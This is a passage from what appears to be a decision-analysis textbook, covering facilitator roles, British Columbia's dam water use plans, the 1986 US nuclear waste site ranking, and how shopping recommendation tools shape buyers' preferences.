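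Declaring interests takes little effort. Phillips's 2025 article states that it was funded by Facilitations Ltd, where he is a director, so readers can allow for this when he describes how well his conferences went. Participants should likewise know who is paying the facilitator and whether the facilitator hopes for more work from the same client.

Tavella and Franco describe a literature divided over whether facilitators should contribute to the content. Phillips and Maryann Phillips argued in 1993 that facilitators should never make substantive contributions. Chris Huxham and Steve Cropper replied in 1994 that such contributions can help if the facilitator does not make them with authority. In the food organisation's workshop, the facilitator's experience helped in one passage and hindered in another.

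Phillips's practice is less strict than his rule. He advises facilitators to offer ideas as questions that begin "I wonder if", and to wait before asking "Have you thought about...?", because asking it too early may contribute content. An idea phrased as a question is still the facilitator's idea, and the group may find a plain statement easier to reject.

The case of the managing director with the dangerous product shows where a facilitator's silence would do harm. He asked Phillips whether he could justify spending up to £11.6 million, the difference in value between a smooth launch and the old product, to ensure a smooth launch. Phillips said yes. But launching the new product with no extra spending was already worth £81.6 million, so a guarantee of a smooth launch was worth at most £7.2 million. The managing director thought he could get close to certainty for less than half of the £11.6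 million. Spending £5.8 million would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a smooth launch from 0.6 to above 0.92.

The group needs an analyst who will contradict the client on a question like this, and also when two objectives count the same benefit twice or a weight no longer matches the range of its scale. How much a safer product is worth compared with profit is a value judgement, so the facilitator should ask for reasons and keep his own answer out of the model. Phillips's suggestion of the typical patient was technical but carried a value judgement, and he would have done better to tell the experts where he got it.

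## Planning water and land use with people who disagree

The people at a decision conference usually work for one organisation, and someone in the room can make the decision. Along a dammed river, the power company, the anglers, the rafting guides, the householders who fear floods and the Indigenous nation whose territory it is have no common boss, and some may have been in dispute for decades. Environmental planners often use structured decision making in such cases. *Structured Decision Making*, a 2012 handbook by Gregory, Failing and colleagues, describes the term as a pragmatic label for ways of helping people think through hard choices with many dimensions. The approach borrows most of its tools from multi-criteria analysis but often leaves out the total score.

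### Redesigning the options

The group clarifies what decision it faces, defines objectives and measures, develops options, estimates their consequences and weighs the tradeoffs. Afterwards, someone monitors what happens and reviews the decision. The group usually goes through the middle steps several times, using a consequence table like the one for the three job offers. This table is for an invented river:

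| | Current operation | High flow all year | High flow in spawning months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spawning habitat (hectares) | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Power revenue lost ($ million a year) | 0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Weeks when the lake is high enough for boating | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| Chance of a flood in a given year | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Suppose the group starts with only the first two options. They can ignore the flood row because it is the same for both. The anglers want high flow all year, and the power company wants no change. Then somebody asks when the fish need the water, and the engineers work out the third option. Compared with current operation, it adds five hectares of habitat but costs $1.2 million a year and loses one week of boating. Keeping the flow high all year would add one more hectare, but it would cost another $1.8 million a year and lose six more weeks of boating.

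Leaving boating aside, anyone who values a hectare of habitat at between $240,000 and $1.8 million a year will choose the third option. So the members can agree on what to do even if they disagree widely about what habitat is worth.

IPBES's *Consequence Tables*, guidance from the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, warns that the mental and emotional demands of choosing from a table can lead to poor outcomes unless the group can reduce the problem to two or three objectives and two or three options. Removing dominated options and objectives on which all the options are equal, as in even swaps, helps the group do this.

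Structured decision making is meant to inform whoever has to decide, so a group can finish without agreeing. A search for consensus gives a veto to anyone who holds out, and a vote would show how many people favour each option, but not why, or how much the losers would lose. In British Columbia, the *Water Use Plan Guidelines* of 1998 required a public report of what participants agreed on, what they disputed and why. If they did not reach consensus, the company holding the water licence chose which operating plan to propose. Water Power Magazine, writing about one of these plans, suggested that people may have cooperated more readily because they did not have to agree.

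### Why British Columbia reopened its dam licences

British Columbia had built dams for a century before it required environmental assessments. The old licences typically limited how high a lake could rise and how much water the operator could divert in a year, but gave no guidance for daily operation. BC Hydro, the province-owned electricity company, ran its dams mainly for power and, in some cases, flood control.

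*Water for Power, Water for Nature* (Mattison, Nowlan and colleagues, 2014) describes how this became untenable in the 1990s. Federal fisheries officials charged the company in 1991 over spills that destroyed fish habitat on the Lower Bridge River. In 1996 the company drained much of a reservoir, and an auditor appointed by the province concluded that this had killed many fish, although a later review disagreed. The company's dams also damaged fish habitat, which the Fisheries Act prohibited, and most of them had no authorisation because they were older than the rule. A plan approved by the federal government would put the company within the law.

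In November 1996 the province announced that every BC Hydro facility would get a water use plan. BC Hydro recruited a committee for each plan through public notices and invitations, while governments and First Nations chose their own representatives. BC Hydro had a seat like any other member, but it also ran the consultation and wrote the draft plan. The comptroller of water rights, the provincial official who issues water licences, made the final decision.

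On the Coquitlam River near Vancouver, the 40 committee members set measures for eight objectives: fish and river flows, wildlife, flood control, drinking water, electricity, recreation, industry, and archaeology and culture. One measure for fish, a proxy for the number of salmon, was the width of river with a suitable depth and speed for salmon at each stage of life. Technical committees and a computer model of the dam then estimated how each operating plan would perform.

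The province also limited what the committees could spend. It compensated BC Hydro for lost electricity by refunding part of its water licence fees, up to a total of $50 million a year. Mattison and colleagues consider this limit a key reason for the programme's success, because it kept the options realistic. It also capped spending on fish, and no committee had discussed whether the cap was set at the right level. The refunds gave BC Hydro's representatives less reason to oppose higher flows. The government later raised the company's fees to cover the refunds, so its customers ultimately paid for them.

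### The Alouette River

The Alouette plan was the first and became the model for the others. The dam is about 64 km east of Vancouver. A tunnel takes water from its lake to another river system, where it can pass through three power stations, so water released into the Alouette generates no electricity. In 1995 the province approved a new power station at Stave Falls on condition that BC Hydro write an operating plan for the Alouette. The committee included community groups, government agencies, BC Hydro and the Katzie First Nation, whose participation did not affect its land claims. It worked from February to July 1996 and agreed on a plan.

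BC Hydro's *Alouette Project Water Use Plan* (2009) followed the recommendations of a second committee, which reached consensus in 2006. The comptroller then ordered, among other things:

| Condition | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Release 1.52 to 2.97 cubic metres a second from the bottom of the dam | All year | Fish habitat downstream |
| Release at least 3 cubic metres a second from the lake surface | 15 April to 14 June | Let young kokanee leave the lake |
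| Raise that release to between 6 and 9 for seven days | Four springs in every eight | Prompt more kokanee to leave |
| Aim to keep the lake at 122.5 metres or higher | 16 July to 5 September | Recreation |
| Aim to keep the lake below 122.6 metres | October to March | Room for floodwater |
| Lower the water below the dam by no more than 5 cm an hour | All year | Avoid stranding fish |

Kokanee are sockeye salmon that live entirely in fresh water, and the committee hoped that some would go to sea and return as ordinary sockeye. Different conditions apply at different times of year, much like the third option for the invented river. Some serve two purposes, since the lake level that allows the spring release also suits recreation.

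It is easier to agree on a river where power is worth little, and the power at stake on the Alouette was small by BC Hydro's standards. The station there has a capacity of 9 megawatts, less than a tenth of 1% of the company's total, and has been out of service since 2010. The new flows on the Coquitlam, by comparison, cost $1 million to $2 million a year in lost revenue.

*Alouette Water Use Plan Monitoring Program Synthesis Report* (Leake and Hall, 2019), a draft by BC Hydro staff, reviews 17 years of fish counts to 2014. Chinook and pink salmon returned to the river, coho increased, and sockeye came back after specialists had considered them locally extinct. These gains can't all be attributed to the flows, because other people were stocking and restoring the river at the same time. Few of the sockeye that go to sea survive to return. The seven-day pulses did not prompt more kokanee to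 leave, and the comptroller dropped the requirement for them in 2018. The monitoring served its purpose, as the committee had asked for it because it was unsure of the benefits.

Heritage fared less well. Archaeologists found eight sites on the lake shore, all eroded or buried by changes in the water level. They rated the sites low to moderate in scientific significance but high in cultural and ethnic significance. Even so, the study recommended no change to the lake levels and left the sites to a separate heritage programme.

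### How much 22 agreements out of 23 mean

The Government of British Columbia's *Water Use Planning* lists 23 facilities that went through the process, and Mattison and colleagues report consensus on 22 of the plans. They were partly assessing their own work, since Mattison was the comptroller during the programme and his co-author Craig Orr sat on the Coquitlam committee.

Committees sometimes reached consensus without enthusiasm. According to Water Power Magazine, the committee for the Duncan Dam reached a "conditional consensus". On the Coquitlam, more than one member blocked every option in a 12-hour meeting in 2001. The committee agreed to study the river further, and in 2003 it unanimously accepted, with reservations, a plan known as "Share the Pain". By then its members and technical advisers had held more than 70 meetings. After that many meetings, people probably understand one another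 well, but they may also badly want to finish.

The exception was the Cheakamus River, between Vancouver and Whistler. Its committee met 25 times and considered 25 operating plans. Late in the process, half of the 16 remaining members objected that the measures for fish did not properly count some side channels that engineers had built as habitat. They wanted to keep the higher flows already in place and monitor them for another three to five years. The other half, including BC Hydro and the federal fisheries department, accepted the measures and preferred lower flows. BC Hydro submitted the plan its half supported. Mattison and colleagues call this the majority view, although they report an even split.

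The comptroller held three public hearings before ordering a revised plan. He raised the minimum summer flow for the rafting companies, which had joined late and refused to endorse the plan. At the Squamish Nation's request, he also shortened the time to the first review from 20 years to five. The new flows still allowed BC Hydro to generate electricity worth about $7 million more a year than the temporary flows did. The members had spent three years working on a table, but half of them did not trust its most important row. If someone had asked them early what the fish measures left out, they might have found the problem in time to fix it.

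### When someone refuses to trade

Some people will not put a price on a salmon run or a burial site. In 1997, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca used the term "protected values" for values that people say they will not trade for anything else, especially money. Baron and Sarah Leshner later found that people often relax these values when the harm is small or unlikely, or when they think of exceptions. So an analyst should find out what a refusal covers before treating it as absolute.

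Suppose a member of the committee for the invented river says that fish come first. She may mean that no amount of power or boating justifies losing any habitat. Then she has to choose high flow all year, even though the last hectare costs $1.8 million, and an additive model would give habitat all the weight. Or, like many people who refuse a tradeoff, she may mean that there is a minimum, such as eight hectares of habitat. Then the analyst can remove current operation from the table and use the other objectives to help choose between the two remaining options.

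Ranking objectives doesn't help when two protected values conflict. The Coquitlam committee put fish and drinking water jointly first and power third. But in late summer, when salmon and people both needed the most water, the river did not have enough for both, even if BC Hydro took only what was left over.

Engineering can sometimes remove the conflict. A new outlet in a dam or a better stream channel can improve habitat without reducing the power supply, often for less than the value of the electricity that would otherwise be lost. If the disagreement is partly about facts, the group can agree to run an experiment. On the Lower Bridge River, where a dam had dried up more than 3 km of riverbed, some scientists expected more water to mean more fish, while others expected fast water to make the habitat worse. The committee recommended testing average flows of 3, 1 and 6 cubic metres a second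 for four years each. The first test increased the total number of young salmon and trout, but mostly because fish moved into the stretch that had been dry. Further downstream the total barely changed, and the number of young chinook fell. A working group that included the St'át'imc, whose territory it is, chose 6 cubic metres a second for the next test.

Analysts have also used constructed scales for cultural and spiritual quality. Failing, Gregory and Higgins (2013) describe one for the Lower Bridge River, based on the river's sound, its smell, the movement of the water and how people can approach it, for example by wading. With such a scale, an option can score worse for making the river quieter or less accessible, even if fish numbers stay the same. Nobody has to put a price on these qualities, but someone will still weigh the score against the dollar figures in the same table.

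### Whose problem the table describes

Some scholars object to the consequence table itself. The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy, who studied wildlife management with the Kluane First Nation in Yukon, argued in 1999 that attempts to integrate Indigenous knowledge keep the parts that fit managers' categories and lose the rest. Leanne Simpson, a Michi Saagiig Nishnaabeg scholar, has argued that recording such knowledge in documents cuts it off from the people and land it belongs to. A consequence table has this problem because it divides a river into separate benefits and assumes that more of one can make up for less of another. Someone who believes that people have duties to the river may reject both the division and the tradeoff.

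Practitioners reply that decision makers tend to ignore whatever the table leaves out. In 2008 the ethnobotanist Nancy Turner, with Gregory, Failing and others, listed losses to Indigenous communities that official assessments miss, such as loss of identity, of knowledge and of control over their own affairs. They argued for making these losses visible to decision makers. The St'át'imc adopted a framework based on structured decision making for later work in their territory, according to Mattison and colleagues.

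This is a good answer to the charge that tables leave out culture, but not to the objection that someone else decides what goes in them. The province limited water use planning to how BC Hydro runs its dams, and excluded the original flooding, resettlement and loss of fisheries. A First Nation could discuss the level of a lake but not what it was owed for the land beneath it. The St'át'imc attended the Bridge River committee's first meetings, tradeoff discussions and final recommendation only as observers, and negotiated separately with BC Hydro over past harm. The plan was delayed eight years until the parties signed that settlement in 2011.

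The Katzie First Nation has also looked beyond the dam's operation. *q̓ic̓əy̓ (Katzie) First Nation Led Rights and Cumulative Effects Assessment* (Ford, Galley and colleagues, 2024) covers the Nation's rights and the combined effects of development on the whole Alouette foodshed.

### What participants thought, and what happened later

McDaniels, Gregory and Fields (1999) call the Alouette process a success in *Democratizing Risk Management*, and two of them later co-wrote the 2012 handbook. Vanderwal's thesis from the same year, *Negotiating restoration*, gives a more independent view based on interviews with participants. It praises the range of people involved, the sharing of information and the fact that BC Hydro carried out the plan. It also finds that the process overlooked existing community organisations, resisted involving the public in technical studies, was not sensitive enough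 to cultural differences and gave the wider public few ways to hold it accountable.

Mattison and colleagues report that many participants on other rivers attributed their agreement mainly to learning together. That explanation is plausible but, like the praise for decision conferences, it rests on participants' impressions. Mattison and colleagues also cite a 2004 review of seven plans, which found that the chosen flows were usually better for fish than the old ones but not always the best available. Despite their reservations, most First Nations did not block consensus, because they saw the plans as an improvement, which does not mean they considered them fair.

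The comptroller turned each plan into a legal order, so BC Hydro could not ignore it. *Evaluating the Outcome of the Cheakamus River Water Use Plan* (2024), a thesis, suggests from the company's documents that it has carried out its duties on the Cheakamus. The effects on fish are harder to judge. Several rivers had temporary flows before their plans, and the monitoring compares the new flows with the temporary ones, not with earlier conditions. A train derailment in 2005 also spilled 40,000 litres of caustic soda into the Cheakamus and killed fish, which made the results there even harder to interpret.

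The reviews have been slow. The comptroller's office expected to review the Alouette order in 2015, but BC Hydro didn't begin the review until 2019. According to BC Hydro's *Alouette Water Use Plan* web page, a committee of First Nations, regulators, local government and others reached consensus in January 2025, and the company applied to the comptroller that December. BC Hydro expects the changes to help fish, protect heritage sites better and make it easier to adapt to climate change. If the comptroller approves, operations will change to benefit the heritage sites about 16 years after the order that commissioned the archaeological study. On the Coquitlam, BC Hydro (2026) was still working on a similar review with the Kwikwetlem First Nation in July 2026.

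## Reporting an analysis to a government: nuclear waste sites

On British Columbia's rivers, people who would live with a decision helped build the table used to make it. When the United States government looked for a place to bury its most radioactive waste, federal staff instead estimated how each site would perform, and federal managers set the weights. The U.S. Department of Energy (1986) published the analysis in May 1986 and recommended three of the five sites for detailed study that same month. One of the three, Hanford in Washington State, had ranked last in the analysis.

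### How five sites reached the list

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 told the Department of Energy to nominate at least five sites and recommend at least three to the president for "characterization". This meant sinking shafts to the depth of the future repository, between 1,000 and 4,000 feet, and testing the rock. The department expected to spend over $500 million on each site before choosing one to build on.

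By 1983 the department had nine candidate sites in six states. It had found seven of them, all in salt, through a national search for suitable rock. It had found the other two, Yucca Mountain in Nevada and Hanford, by starting from land that the government already used for nuclear work. At Hanford, the department dropped locations outside the federal land because they were not obviously better than those inside it.

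The department then grouped the nine by geological setting and nominated the best in each group. This left three sites in salt (Davis Canyon in Utah, Deaf Smith County in Texas and Richton Dome in Mississippi), one in tuff, or compacted volcanic ash (Yucca Mountain), and one in basalt (Hanford).

In December 1984 the Department of Energy ranked five candidate sites with three simple scoring methods and proposed to study Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford. It received more than 20,000 comments, many about the scoring, so it commissioned a formal analysis. *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites for the Disposal of Nuclear Waste* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987) is a later journal account of that analysis.

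### Who supplied the facts and who supplied the values

Six panels of technical specialists estimated each site's performance, and four senior managers from the department's waste office answered the questions about values used to set the weights. Neither group saw the other's answers until the analysts combined them, which is a good safeguard against people adjusting estimates or weights to suit a site they already prefer. However, nobody from the states or tribes concerned set any weights.

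The analysts used 14 measures for the 80 or so years before the repository would close. Eight counted deaths, split by whether they were among workers or the public, at the repository or during transport, and from radiation or other causes such as traffic accidents. Three covered the environment, one covered effects on local communities, and two covered costs.

After closure, the only aim was to prevent harm to health, in the first 10,000 years and in the 90,000 after that. The specialists could not predict where people would live or what they would eat so far ahead, so they used a proxy, the amount of radioactive material that would escape relative to the limit set by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They scored each site from 0 to 10 using written descriptions of hypothetical sites. For the first 10,000 years, a score of 2 meant releases at the limit, 4 meant a tenth of the limit,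 and 10 meant a ten-thousandth.

They scored each site under normal conditions and under whichever of 13 unplanned conditions could matter there, such as an earthquake or someone drilling into the repository. To learn how reliable their probability estimates were, they practised on questions with known answers. They scored by secret ballot, discussed the results and agreed on a set of scores. When they repeated the exercise two weeks later, the scores changed only slightly.

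The managers decided that the value of a site should fall in a straight line as releases rose, from 100 for none to 0 at the EPA limit. To weigh the two periods against each other, they compared two imaginary sites:

| | Released in the first 10,000 years | Released in the next 90,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Site A | Almost nothing | 100 times the limit |
| Site B | 10 times the limit | Almost nothing |

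They heard arguments for A, because the regulations emphasise the first 10,000 years, and for B, because it releases a tenth as much in total. They decided the two were equal, since the yearly rates of release are about the same. This gives weights of 0.526 for the first period and 0.474 for the second. But the scale for the second period runs to nine times the limit, so a given release counts about ten times as much if it happens before year 10,000 (0.526 ÷ (0.474 ÷ 9)).

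### What the analysis found

All five sites scored above 99.7 out of 100 for long-term safety. To make the differences easier to picture, the last column gives a rough conversion into deaths. The EPA had estimated that releases at its limit would cause about 10 cancer deaths over 10,000 years for every 1,000 tonnes of waste, or about 700 for a repository of 70,000 tonnes. The column applies that figure to the department's expected releases, assuming future populations resemble those of the 1980s.

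| | Long-term safety score | Expected releases over 100,000 years, as a share of the EPA's 10,000-year limit | Implied cancer deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis Canyon | 99.99 | 0.11% | 0.8 |
| Richton Dome | 99.99 | 0.12% | 0.8 |
| Deaf Smith | 99.98 | 0.34% | 2.4 |
| Yucca Mountain | 99.98 | 0.34% | 2.4 |
| Hanford | 99.76 | 3.4% | 24 |

The order barely changed when the analysts multiplied the chance of disruptions by ten, raised or lowered all releases tenfold, assumed more aversion to risk, or changed the weights of the two periods. Hanford's result was also the least certain. Under the specialists' pessimistic scores for normal conditions, it would release a tenth of the limit in the first 10,000 years, which the same conversion puts at about 70 deaths. The specialists gave Hanford between one chance in ten and one in five of releasing less than a given salt site.

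The sites differed much more on effects before closure. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) gives these rankings, with 1 as the best:

| | Health and safety | Environment and communities | Cost | All 14 measures before closure | The same without cost | Overall, with long-term safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
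| Yucca Mountain (chosen) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Richton Dome | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Deaf Smith (chosen) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Davis Canyon | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Hanford (chosen) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The sites' overall ranking is the same as their ranking on cost. If cost is left out, their ranking for the years before closure is the same as their ranking on environment and communities. Health and safety doesn't determine the order in either case.

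### Why the department chose Hanford anyway

The department argued that cost had too much influence. Its siting guidelines ranked long-term safety first and put cost in the least important group of considerations, and the cost estimates were preliminary. Much of Hanford's extra cost also lay decades ahead, so discounting future spending would reduce it. When cost was left out, Hanford ranked first on the effects before closure. The department added that studying different types of rock would protect the programme if one type turned out to have a hidden flaw.

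It also cited a review by a board of the National Academy of Sciences, which had concluded that the method's main use was "to illuminate the factors involved in a decision". The board thought the ranking's heavy dependence on cost supported that view. This is a reason not to follow the ranking mechanically, but it doesn't mean cost should be left out.

The case for leaving cost out is weak. The department dismissed differences in long-term safety because they were small, but it dismissed differences in cost, however large, because it considered cost an unimportant category. The weight given to an objective depends on how much the sites differ on it. If they barely differ in safety but differ greatly in cost, cost can reasonably decide between them, even for someone who cares far more about safety.

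Leaving cost out also did not put safety first. Hanford came last on health and safety before closure and on long-term safety. It led only on the environment and communities, presumably because it was already a nuclear site. The department noted that Hanford's higher transport risks were mostly not from radiation, and its guidelines ranked radiation safety above transport. Even so, it is hard to find safety reasons for preferring Hanford to the salt sites.

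It argued for Deaf Smith over Richton Dome because Deaf Smith ranked in the top three in most combinations of measures, while Richton ranged from first to fourth. In the five rankings above that leave out long-term safety, Deaf Smith came second once and third four times. Richton came first once, second twice and fourth twice. Counting places like this ignores how much better one site is than another, and the count depends on which combinations someone chooses.

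Gregory and Lichtenstein (1987) came to a similar view of the two documents in *A Review of the High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository Siting Analysis*. They thought the analysis was well done, though they had concerns about the probabilities and questioned two of the scales and some of the tradeoffs. They called the logic of the recommendation "weak and unconvincing".

### How much the framing mattered

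The department's own figures show what several choices could and could not have changed.

| Choice | Alternative | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on long-term safety against everything else | Any other weight | Hanford stays last, and Richton stays ahead of Deaf Smith |
| Releases before year 10,000 count ten times as much as later ones | Count them equally | Hanford's safety score falls from 99.76 to 99.66, and the order stays the same |
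| Cost counts | Leave it out | Hanford goes from last to first before closure |
| A release does the same harm at every site | A release at Yucca Mountain harms a third as many people | Yucca Mountain goes from joint third to first on long-term safety |
| Rank sites one by one | Insist on three types of rock | Hanford and Yucca Mountain are certain to be chosen |

Hanford ranks last under any weighting because it was last both before and after closure. The weight on long-term safety had little effect on the other sites' ranking either. With a 90% weight, Hanford's 0.23-point deficit to Richton on long-term safety would count for about 0.21 points. A lead of 2.1 points on the 100-point scale for the years before closure, which would carry the other 10%, would cancel that out. Yucca Mountain would need a lead of only about a tenth of a point on that scale to stay ahead of Richton. So the department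 could give long-term safety most of the weight, as its guidelines required, and cost would still decide the ranking.

The choice of proxy may have mattered more. The academy's board had asked the department to consider how material would travel from each site to people. The department replied that escaped material would not reach the surface within 100,000 years and that the likely routes were wells and boreholes. Groundwater around Yucca Mountain does not drain into major rivers, while Hanford lies beside the Columbia. If a release in a desert would reach fewer people, the proxy understated Yucca Mountain's safety compared with the other sites. It could have hidden an advantage for Hanford only if releases there were much less harmful than elsewhere, which seems unlikely.

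The rule about rock types almost settled the choice. Hanford was the only basalt site and Yucca Mountain the only tuff site, so a set with three types of rock had to include both, plus one salt site. The analysis could help only in choosing among the salt sites, and it favoured Richton, which the department passed over. The rule was legitimate, since Congress had asked for different types of rock where practicable, but it meant that Hanford's inclusion depended on the earlier decision to search federal nuclear land.

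The department could not test the effect of leaving out sites or objectives. It had dropped two of the Gulf Coast salt domes and one site each in Texas and Utah before anyone scored them with this method, and none of its measures covered whether a state or tribe would accept the repository.

### Studying three sites at once

The department acknowledged that ranking single sites is different from choosing a set of three. For example, if all salt turned out to have a flaw, three salt sites would fail together. The best set also depends on what each study is likely to reveal and how much it costs.

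Keeney (1987), in *An Analysis of the Portfolio of Sites to Characterize for Selecting a Nuclear Repository*, pointed out that the department had chosen its three sites without analysing this problem. By then the estimated cost of studying a site had risen to $1 billion. He compared different sets of three sites, and compared studying them all at once with studying them one at a time. He found that one at a time was better, mainly because the studies were so expensive.

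Simple arithmetic, with an invented probability, shows why. Suppose each site has an 80% chance of proving suitable, independently of the others. Studying three at once costs $3 billion. If the department studies one and moves to the next only after a failure, the expected cost in billions is

1 + 0.2 + 0.2² = 1.24

The drawback is that each site that fails adds years, and if the first site passes, nobody finds out whether another would have been better. The department could not have adopted this plan on its own, because the law required it to recommend at least three sites.

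### Objections and the 1987 law

Energy Secretary John Herrington announced the three sites on 28 May 1986, with the president's approval. The same day, he dropped the search for a second repository, which the 1982 law had also required and many people expected to be in the eastern half of the country. The western states could no longer expect another region to take a share of the waste. *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986), in the trade newsletter The Radioactive Exchange, carried a headline warning that dropping the search endangered the whole programme.

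Nevada, Texas and Washington sued. Critics in those states and in Congress accused the department of overriding its own analysis, or of using it to justify a decision it had already made. The department did override its analysis when it chose Hanford, and when it chose Deaf Smith over the higher-ranked Richton.

The charge that the department used the analysis as cover is harder to judge. After more than a year of further work, the department chose the same three sites it had proposed in 1984. But the managers set their weights without seeing the scores, and an agency looking for cover would probably not publish an analysis that ranked one of its chosen sites last. More likely, the analysts worked honestly and their results had little influence on the officials above them.

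In December 1987 Congress ended the argument by amending the law to make the department study only Yucca Mountain, stop work at Hanford and Deaf Smith, and give up the second repository. Nevadans called the amendment the "Screw Nevada" bill. At the time, the Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington, while Nevada had only two seats in the House.

Congress had chosen the site that came first in the analysis and adopted a plan that resembled Keeney's sequence, but this doesn't show that the analysis persuaded it. The rising cost of studying three sites and the weakness of Nevada's delegation would be enough to explain the vote.

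Nevada never accepted the decision. Congress overrode the state's formal objection in 2002, and the department applied for a licence in 2008. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped funding the project the following year. In 2026 the country still has no repository for spent fuel from its power plants, and most of it remains where it was produced.

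### Britain's committee

Britain had already used multi-criteria analysis to choose among repository sites before its Committee on Radioactive Waste Management began work. Phillips defended the analysis in *Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Recommending Sites to Be Investigated*, as a witness for Nirex, the waste company, which wanted to build an underground laboratory near Gosforth in Cumbria. The government refused permission in 1997. Nirex did not publish its list of rival sites until 2005, so for years the British public could not compare the chosen site with the others, as Americans could with theirs.

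The committee, which worked from 2003 to 2006, had the easier task of saying what Britain should do with its waste, not where to put it. Specialists scored the options, such as long-term storage and deep burial, and the committee's members set the weights. The members also ranked the options by overall judgement, without adding up scores. Both methods put deep burial ahead of storage, so the recommendation did not depend on the arithmetic. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, though, because the same people used both methods after the same discussions.

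One scientist was dismissed from the committee in 2005 and another resigned, and both complained that it gave too little weight to scientific expertise. The government still accepted the committee's main recommendations in 2006, including deep burial and the principle that communities should volunteer to host a repository. Parts of Cumbria came forward, but the search there ended in 2013 when the county council voted against going further, although the two borough councils involved were in favour.

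### What publishing the analysis achieved

In its 1986 report, the U.S. Department of Energy hoped a formal analysis would help it judge which sites were worth studying, make its decision more credible and help settle conflicts. The analysis did the first of these by showing that all five sites looked safe enough on the available evidence and that the choice depended heavily on how much weight to give cost.

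The analysis did not make the decision more credible, because the Department of Energy departed from the ranking for reasons that were easy to attack. But it let outsiders criticize those reasons precisely, since anyone could see that Hanford came last and which measures had to be dropped to change that. Had the department kept to the simple methods of 1984, critics would have had to show this themselves.

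It also did not settle the conflict. The British committee's experience suggests that a better method would not have been enough. Its recommendation was well received, but a council still refused to continue the search for a site. The American analysis did not consider acceptance, though a state that resists for decades adds to the cost of a repository and may prevent it from opening.

The department pointed out that other people could easily rerun the model with their own values. It could have asked officials from the five states and the affected tribes to do this before it chose. Their answers would have shown whether they disagreed with the managers about values, disagreed with the specialists about the rock, or objected to the federal government deciding at all.

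## Choosing which attributes a shopping tool asks about

Readers of the Department of Energy's report could see which measures decided the ranking of the waste sites. A shopper using a site's product finder can see which features it asks about, but not which ones its designer left out.

Researchers call this kind of product finder an electronic recommendation agent. The marketing researchers Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray explain in *Double Agents* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that the agent asks the shopper about her preferences for certain attributes, then lists products with the best matches at the top. Their chapter in *Online Consumer Psychology* (Haugtvedt, Machleit and Yalch, 2005) gives the example of a General Motors site that asked visitors which body types they liked, how much they cared about acceleration and fuel economy, and what they would spend.

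A shopping tool typically uses some version of the additive value model, with weights based on the shopper's answers. A designer does the analyst's job of choosing the attributes, but does it in advance for all shoppers and isn't there to ask each one what else matters to her.

An attribute that the designer leaves out has a weight of zero. Suppose the woman with three job offers uses a job site, and her weights are 0.5 for pay, 0.4 for evenings and 0.1 for learning. If the site asks about only two of these, it rescales those two weights to sum to 1.

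| What the site asks about | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, evenings and learning | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Pay and evenings | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Pay and learning | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Evenings and learning | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Job B can come first, second or last, although she has not changed her mind about anything.

Designers nearly always have to leave out some attributes. Murray and Häubl point out that many products have too many to ask about, and that designers tend to pick attributes that all the products share and that are given as numbers. This also favours proxies, which are often easy to count. A seller may have a self-interested reason for the choice, such as drawing attention away from a weak point. Häubl and Murray call tools that serve both the shopper and the seller "double agents".

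### What shoppers gain

In *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*, Häubl and Trifts (2000) used a simulated online store to test a recommendation agent and a table for comparing selected products side by side. Shoppers with the agent searched less, seriously considered fewer but better products, and made better purchases. The comparison table also led to shorter, better shortlists and improved some measures of decision quality.

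People usually have to choose between deciding well and saving effort, but Ariely and colleagues explain how an agent can offer both. If its ranking agrees closely with the shopper's own preferences, the best of the few products she looks at will be almost as good for her as the best in the whole store. But if the agent ignores an attribute she cares about, its ranking may differ greatly from her own, as when the job site asks only about evenings and learning.

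### The tent experiment

In an experiment published in 2003, Häubl and Murray tested whether the attributes a shopping tool asks about change what people want. Participants shopped for a backpacking tent in an online store with the help of an agent. The agent asked one group how important weight and warranty were to them, and the other group how important durability and the fabric of the outer layer were. It ranked the tents on those two answers alone, though shoppers could still look at every tent.

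The researchers also varied the tents on sale. In one version of the store, lighter tents were less durable, so shoppers had to give up one quality to get the other. In another, lighter tents were also more durable.

Most shoppers chose a tent that was better on the attributes the agent had asked about. The effect was strongest when the lighter tents were less durable, and in that case the vast majority chose this way. The researchers found no effect when the lighter tents were also more durable.

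These choices alone don't show that anyone's preferences had changed. The agent ranked light tents highest for one group and durable tents highest for the other, so people who just picked something near the top would produce the same result. So the researchers also asked participants to choose between pairs of tents after shopping, with no agent and no ranking. Shoppers whose preferences the agent had affected still showed a 48% greater preference for the attributes it had included than for those it had left out.

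An effect of that size could decide a close choice. Suppose, for illustration, that a job site changed the woman's relative weights by 48%. If it asked about evenings but not pay, her price for a weekly evening hour would rise from $2,000 a year to $2,960. If it asked about pay but not evenings, her price would fall to about $1,350. She would take job B in the first case and job A in the second, because the jobs tie at a price of $2,250.

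The test with pairs shows that the effect continues after people stop using the agent, but not how long it lasts. It may last longer than the brief shifts that Simon and colleagues observed while people were deciding. In *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults*, Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues expect a choice to affect the next one less when people accept a preselected option, because accepting is more passive than choosing. Rating an attribute's importance is active, so it may affect later choices more than accepting a site's preset weights would.

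### Why asking about an attribute makes it count for more

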